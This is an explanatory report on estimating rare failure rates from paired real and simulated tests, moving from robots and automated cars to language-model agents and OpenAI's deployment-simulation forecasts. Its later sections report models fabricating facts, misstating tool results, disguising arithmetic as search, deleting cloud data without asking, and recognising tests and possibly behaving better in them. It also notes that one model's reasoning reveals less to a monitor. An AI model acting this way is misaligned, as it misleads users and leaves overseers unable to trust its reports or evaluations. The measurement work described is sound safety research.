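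SureSim saved less than the formula suggests, which is up to 49 percent for a correlation of 0.70. This is probably partly because its confidence intervals are valid for any number of tests, while the usual ones are only approximate in small samples. In an experiment where Badithela and colleagues used one simulator in place of reality, the control-variate intervals appeared to miss the true value more often as the number of additional simulations grew.

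Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, used the same estimator for an arm grasping a letter-shaped block. For each of two control programs, they ran 1,000 simulations, three sets of 20 pairs, and 300 further real trials as a reference. For the program π₀.₅, whose reference success rate was 65 percent, the three real-only estimates were 75, 55 and 75 percent, and the corrected ones were 70, 66 and 71 percent. For π₀, the standard deviation of the three estimates fell from 5.8 to 2.9 percentage points.

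This is weak evidence for the method. The published counts of paired successes and failures imply that the correlation between real and simulated results is only about 0.32 for π₀.₅ and 0.48 for π₀. For both, the differences between real and simulated results vary more than the real results do, so a correction with a weight of 1 should have made the estimates slightly less precise. Three sets are too few to measure the spread reliably, and the improvement may be due to chance.

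### Why rare failures are harder

In the SureSim tests, simulation was least useful for the three easier starting positions. π₀ scored 0.98 on average from those positions, so there were few failures for the simulator to predict.

For a rare failure that is equally common in reality and in simulation, the correlation is about the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces in the same case. A correlation of 0.8 means the simulator reproduces about 80 percent of individual failures, which is much harder than matching the overall rate. Even at that correlation, estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10 percent takes about 3.6 million real tests, compared with about 10 million without simulation.

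Suppose engineers have only 1,000 pairs. The agent really fails in 10 of every million cases, but the simulator reproduces only 2 of those 10 and produces no false failures. A hundred million additional simulations estimate the simulated rate of 2 per million precisely. The corrected estimate then depends on whether the pairs include a failure that the simulator missed:

| Missed failures among the 1,000 pairs | Probability | Corrected estimate, per million |
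|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 2 |
| One | 0.8% | 1,002 |

The estimate is unbiased, since it averages 10 per million over many repetitions, but any single result is either five times too low or 100 times too high. When it is too low, every measured difference is zero, so the usual formula gives the correction a standard error of zero. The 95 percent confidence interval is then about 1.7 to 2.3 per million, far below the true rate. Estimating the best weight, β*, doesn't help either, because the pairs will almost certainly contain no real or simulated failures, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

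If 1,000 pairs contain no missed failure, the 3/n limit shows only that the simulator misses fewer than about 3,000 failures per million cases. The 1,000 real tests alone give the same limit on the total failure rate, so the simulations have not lowered it. Showing that the simulator misses fewer than 10 per million would take about 300,000 pairs.

Some simulators make failures look like successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) studies world models, neural networks that generate video of what would happen if a robot took given actions. The paper compared predicted and true success rates in 24 combinations of task, difficulty and control program. According to a line fitted to the baseline model's results, a robot that always failed would appear to succeed in almost 9 percent of trials, because the generated videos showed failed grasps as completed. The paper's own model reduced the average error from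 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The true rates came from a physics simulator, so the comparison doesn't show how well either model would predict a real robot's success rate. An error of 7 points may be acceptable for a robot that succeeds half the time, but it is 70 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

### Choosing which cases to test

Engineers can learn more from each real test by choosing cases that are dangerous in simulation. If they stage 50 simulated crashes on a test track with a dummy vehicle, they can see how many also happen in reality. This corrects for false failures but doesn't reveal missed failures, which are spread among the millions of cases that are safe in simulation.

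As in importance sampling, engineers must weight the results to correct for the uneven selection, and the sample can still miss the rare cases with the largest weights. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, encountered this problem with credit-card fraud. Their test set had 142,404 transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent, and each method could check about 3,560. When a model's predictions guided which transactions to check, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the method, compared with 92 percent for random selection. The researchers suspect that the small number of frauds caused the low coverage and that the frauds the model confidently misclassified made it worse. The model had given 39 of the 223 a probability of fraud below 1 percent.

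Importance sampling can also make failures common enough to compare. *Ensemble approximate control variate estimators* (2021) combines it with control variates to estimate rare failure probabilities. The combination suits comparisons of a fast simulator with a detailed one, or of a simulator with a test track, where engineers can control the disturbances. It can't be used this way on public roads, because engineers can't make other drivers cut in more often.

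### Using minimum distance instead of failures

Engineers can measure a minimum distance in every pair, even when nothing goes wrong. They can also count an intermediate event, such as the agent coming within a metre of another road user. If that happens in 1 in 100 cases, 1,000 pairs contain about ten such events, enough for a rough correction. Estimating a crash rate from the corrected rate of these events requires extrapolation, with the same assumptions about the tail that all near-miss methods need.

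Correcting the average distance is easier, but it is less useful because two agents with the same average can have very different crash rates. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and that safety validation also requires measures of the tail of the distribution.

A high correlation can also hide errors that matter close to a crash. In the intersection tests, the reported variance implies that the closest distance had a standard deviation of about 12 metres across scenes, assuming the study measured it in metres. With a correlation of 0.995, the real distance still differs from the best linear prediction by a standard deviation of about 1.2 metres. That is small compared with the variation between scenes, but more than the difference between a close pass and a collision.

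Engineers could instead fit a distribution to the differences between real and simulated distances, add a random difference from it to each simulated distance, and count how often the result reaches zero. This method assumes that differences in dangerous cases resemble those in ordinary ones, and that the fitted distribution is accurate for the largest differences. As with extrapolation from near misses, both assumptions can fail if the real car misses a pedestrian that the simulated car detects. If that happens once in 100,000 cases, a thousand pairs will almost certainly contain no example of it.

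### Which cases the correction covers

The corrected failure rate applies to the distribution from which engineers drew the real cases, and the additional simulations must come from the same distribution. Pairing corrects errors in how a given case unfolds, but not errors in how often a fitted traffic model generates that case.

SureSim shows how the two sets can differ. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects for the pairs but took the objects for the additional simulations from an online collection, removing those unlike any in the real set. Even so, in the test with four starting positions, π₀'s average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the others. Its real average was 0.825, which the correction formula lowers to about 0.78. The corrected figure describes performance on the online objects only if the simulator's average error is the same for them as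 for the real ones, which nobody tested. Comparing the two simulated averages is a useful check, but when failures are rare, the paired simulations will usually contain none, whether or not the distributions match.

The real cases may not represent ordinary operation either. Luo and colleagues note that developers often collect data mainly from interesting or safety-critical situations. Developers can correct for this oversampling with weights if they know how much more often they selected those situations. But as with perception error models, nothing can replace conditions that are absent from the data. If all the pairs come from dry weather, the correction leaves out any failures that the simulator misses in rain.

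Engineers also need new pairs after a software update, because the simulator's average error may be different for the new version.

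## Estimating failure rates of language-model agents

When the agent under test is a language model that uses tools, its failure rate depends on the assumed disturbances in the same way. The agent works on a user's request in steps, for example by searching the web, querying a company's database or running commands. The disturbances are the user's messages, the tools' outputs and the state of the software environment, such as a file that a colleague has just changed. A failure might be deleting data without permission or claiming to have finished work it has not done.

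The nominal disturbance model is the source of the agent's inputs in a test. Developers can write or select test prompts, sample past conversations, or have a second language model play the user. This choice can change the measured failure rate several hundredfold. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 percent of GPT-5.4's responses to difficult prompts broke OpenAI's harassment rules, compared with 0.063 percent in ordinary use. OpenAI had chosen those prompts because they had made earlier models misbehave.

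### Extrapolating to the worst query

A test may contain a thousand queries, while a widely used model answers billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a harmful answer on one attempt and a harmless one on the next. The probability p of a harmful answer is the query's elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

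1. Estimate p for every test query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach each score.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. The score at that point gives the forecast for the worst of the n queries.

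The straight line comes from extreme value theory and implies that −ln p for the worst query falls as a power of n. Suppose the highest p is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, the highest p among 100,000 queries is about 1.7 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared it with fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. The table shows the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

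| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but some forecasts were much better. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, forecasts of the highest p were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for forecasts based on the normal distribution.

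These experiments test extrapolation to more queries of the same kind. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries from one instruction, and both the test set and the simulated deployment came from that pool. Jones and colleagues state that they assume test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that real users may adapt their queries to the model or use it in new settings. Suppose the average p in the test is one in a million, but 1 in 10,000 real queries is of a type absent from the test and has a p of 10 percent. The real failure rate would then be about 11 per million. A test of 1,000 real queries would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one of that type.

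### Simulated users compared with people

Developers often use a language model to play the user when testing an agent that talks to people. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, has 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The simulated customer explains a problem, the agent looks up and changes records, and a program checks whether the final database is correct.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 as the agent with customers played by 451 people, in about three conversations per task, and by 31 language models. The agent failed in 36.4 percent of conversations with people and in 22.2 percent with the most favourable simulator. Most of the general-purpose models also produced a lower failure rate than people did.

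The simulated customers were more cooperative than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people, and 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent for people. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once, so the agent rarely had to work with incomplete information. However, the agent failed more often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the role-play instructions, not to greater realism.

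The definition of failure matters here too. Participants judged 71 percent of the conversations that the program marked as failures to be successes. Of the conversations it marked as successes, they judged 33 percent to be failures or only partial successes. If partial successes count as failures, these figures imply that participants saw a failure rate of about 32 percent, close to the program's 36 percent. However, only about 11 percent of conversations were failures by both standards.

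Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested GPT-4o as the agent on the benchmark's shop tasks. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. They then had people play the customer in 18 tasks, three at each of six success levels from 0 to 100 percent with simulated customers. The agent's average success rate with US participants was 45.2 percent, fairly close to the 50 percent average implied by the task selection. But within each level, the rates with human and simulated customers differed by an average of 15 percentage points. With people, the agent succeeded 31 percent of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated customers, and 39 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60 percent of simulated runs.

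Part of that gap may be chance. The researchers ran each task only five times with simulated customers, and an agent that succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the differences between groups of people. The agent failed in 49 percent of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 61 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. An overall failure rate should therefore be weighted by how often the agent serves each group of users, as well as by how often it faces each task.

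### Predicted and observed rates

Replaying past conversations avoids the need to simulate the user. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, removed the last response and had a new model write a replacement. Another language model, the grader, checked each replacement for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

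The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127 | 322 | 268 |
| Misstated or invented tool results | 198 | 207 | 65 |
| Hateful content | 25 | 39 | 18 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 16 | 16 | 25 |
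| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35 | 11 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across three releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half between releases, the forecasts got the direction right 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts did about as well overall as assuming that the model would behave like its predecessor. They were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 whose rates had changed by at least half.

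The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the release, then replaced them six weeks later with forecasts from an improved simulation, before looking at the outcomes. The original forecasts did not significantly outperform either the previous model's rates or estimates from difficult prompts. After later corrections, the replacements narrowly outperformed the estimates from difficult prompts (p = 0.047) but still did not significantly outperform the previous model's rates.

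Chance can't explain the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. In a sample of about 200,000 conversations, 1.7 per 100,000 is about three cases, and the Poisson interval extends only to 4.4 per 100,000. To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own conversations. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / observed = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / observed)

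The first factor measures the change in what users asked, and the second measures how well the simulation reproduced the real software environment. The first factor was at most about 2.5 in either direction for every behaviour, so the second must account for at least an eightfold error in the case of calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software that served real users.

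Even a forecast that closely matches the observed rate accounts for only part of the real failure rate. The study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The forecast and the observed rate both depend on the same grader, so they omit any misbehaviour it can't detect. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

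Later forecasts have been harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, predicted 56 harassment violations per 100,000 responses. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably came from changes in measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that such changes prevented a fair check of its GPT-5.5 forecasts.

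### Simulating a coding agent's tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and developers can't let an unreleased model repeat them on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulator access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the rate was 11.6 percent.

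Like average realism scores for simulated traffic, this test can miss rare unrealistic behaviour. If the simulated tools behaved unrealistically in 1 session in 1,000, the 49.5 percent would change by only about 0.05 percentage points. But OpenAI found severe misbehaviour in about 1 in 10,000 of GPT-5.5's simulated sessions, so a few unrealistic sessions could account for most of the measured rate.

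The simulation predicted more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when its staff used GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the forecast, although some of the simulated sessions came from staff using an earlier version of the same model, which made the conditions easier to match.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags come from a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour. If, for example, the monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's cases but only 60 percent of Astra's, the true reduction in severe misbehaviour would be about 30 percent.

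### Requests that change after release

A language model's abilities affect which tasks it is given, because users choose the tasks and attempt harder ones when a new model seems able to do them. An automated car's abilities have little effect on the weather or the road layout, though other drivers may change their behaviour around it. Suppose an agent fails in 1 of 1,000 long tasks and 1 of 100,000 short ones. If 2 percent of requests are long, the overall failure rate is about 30 per million. If users respond to the release by raising that share to 20 percent, the failure rate rises to 208 per million, although the agent is no worse at either kind of task.

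In the GPT-5.4 study, changes in users' requests caused much smaller errors than this. But the old and new models were similar, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show what would happen if a model's abilities changed a lot. They suggest using the most recent conversations, because some rates varied considerably from week to week even without a new release.

Estimates can be less accurate when they rely on older data and use has changed more. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to predict the behaviour of recent models. On average, the predictions were within about a factor of three for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But for six behaviours linked to tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.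 Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. The people who shared them may also differ from typical ChatGPT users, so the age of the data may not explain the whole error.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if something in the input suggests a test, whereas a driving system normally applies the same rules in simulation as on the road. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own sessions as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of sessions from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones.

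Let a be the share of test cases that the model recognises, and c its failure probability in those cases divided by its failure probability in the rest. If real use never looks like a test, then

measured rate / real rate = 1 − a(1 − c)

With a = 0.99 and c = 0.1, the measured rate is about one-ninth of the true rate. With a = 0.05, it is less than 5 percent too low, and this smaller error is the main advantage of replaying real conversations. Importance weights can't correct the error, because prompts that look like tests hardly ever occur in real use and would get weights close to zero.

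The value of c is much less certain than the value of a. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted or act on it. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14 percent of samples. If the model never failed in those samples and behaved normally in the rest, the measured failure rate would be 14 percent too low. The error could be larger if the model also recognised tests without mentioning it. The measured rate could also be too high, since OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment.
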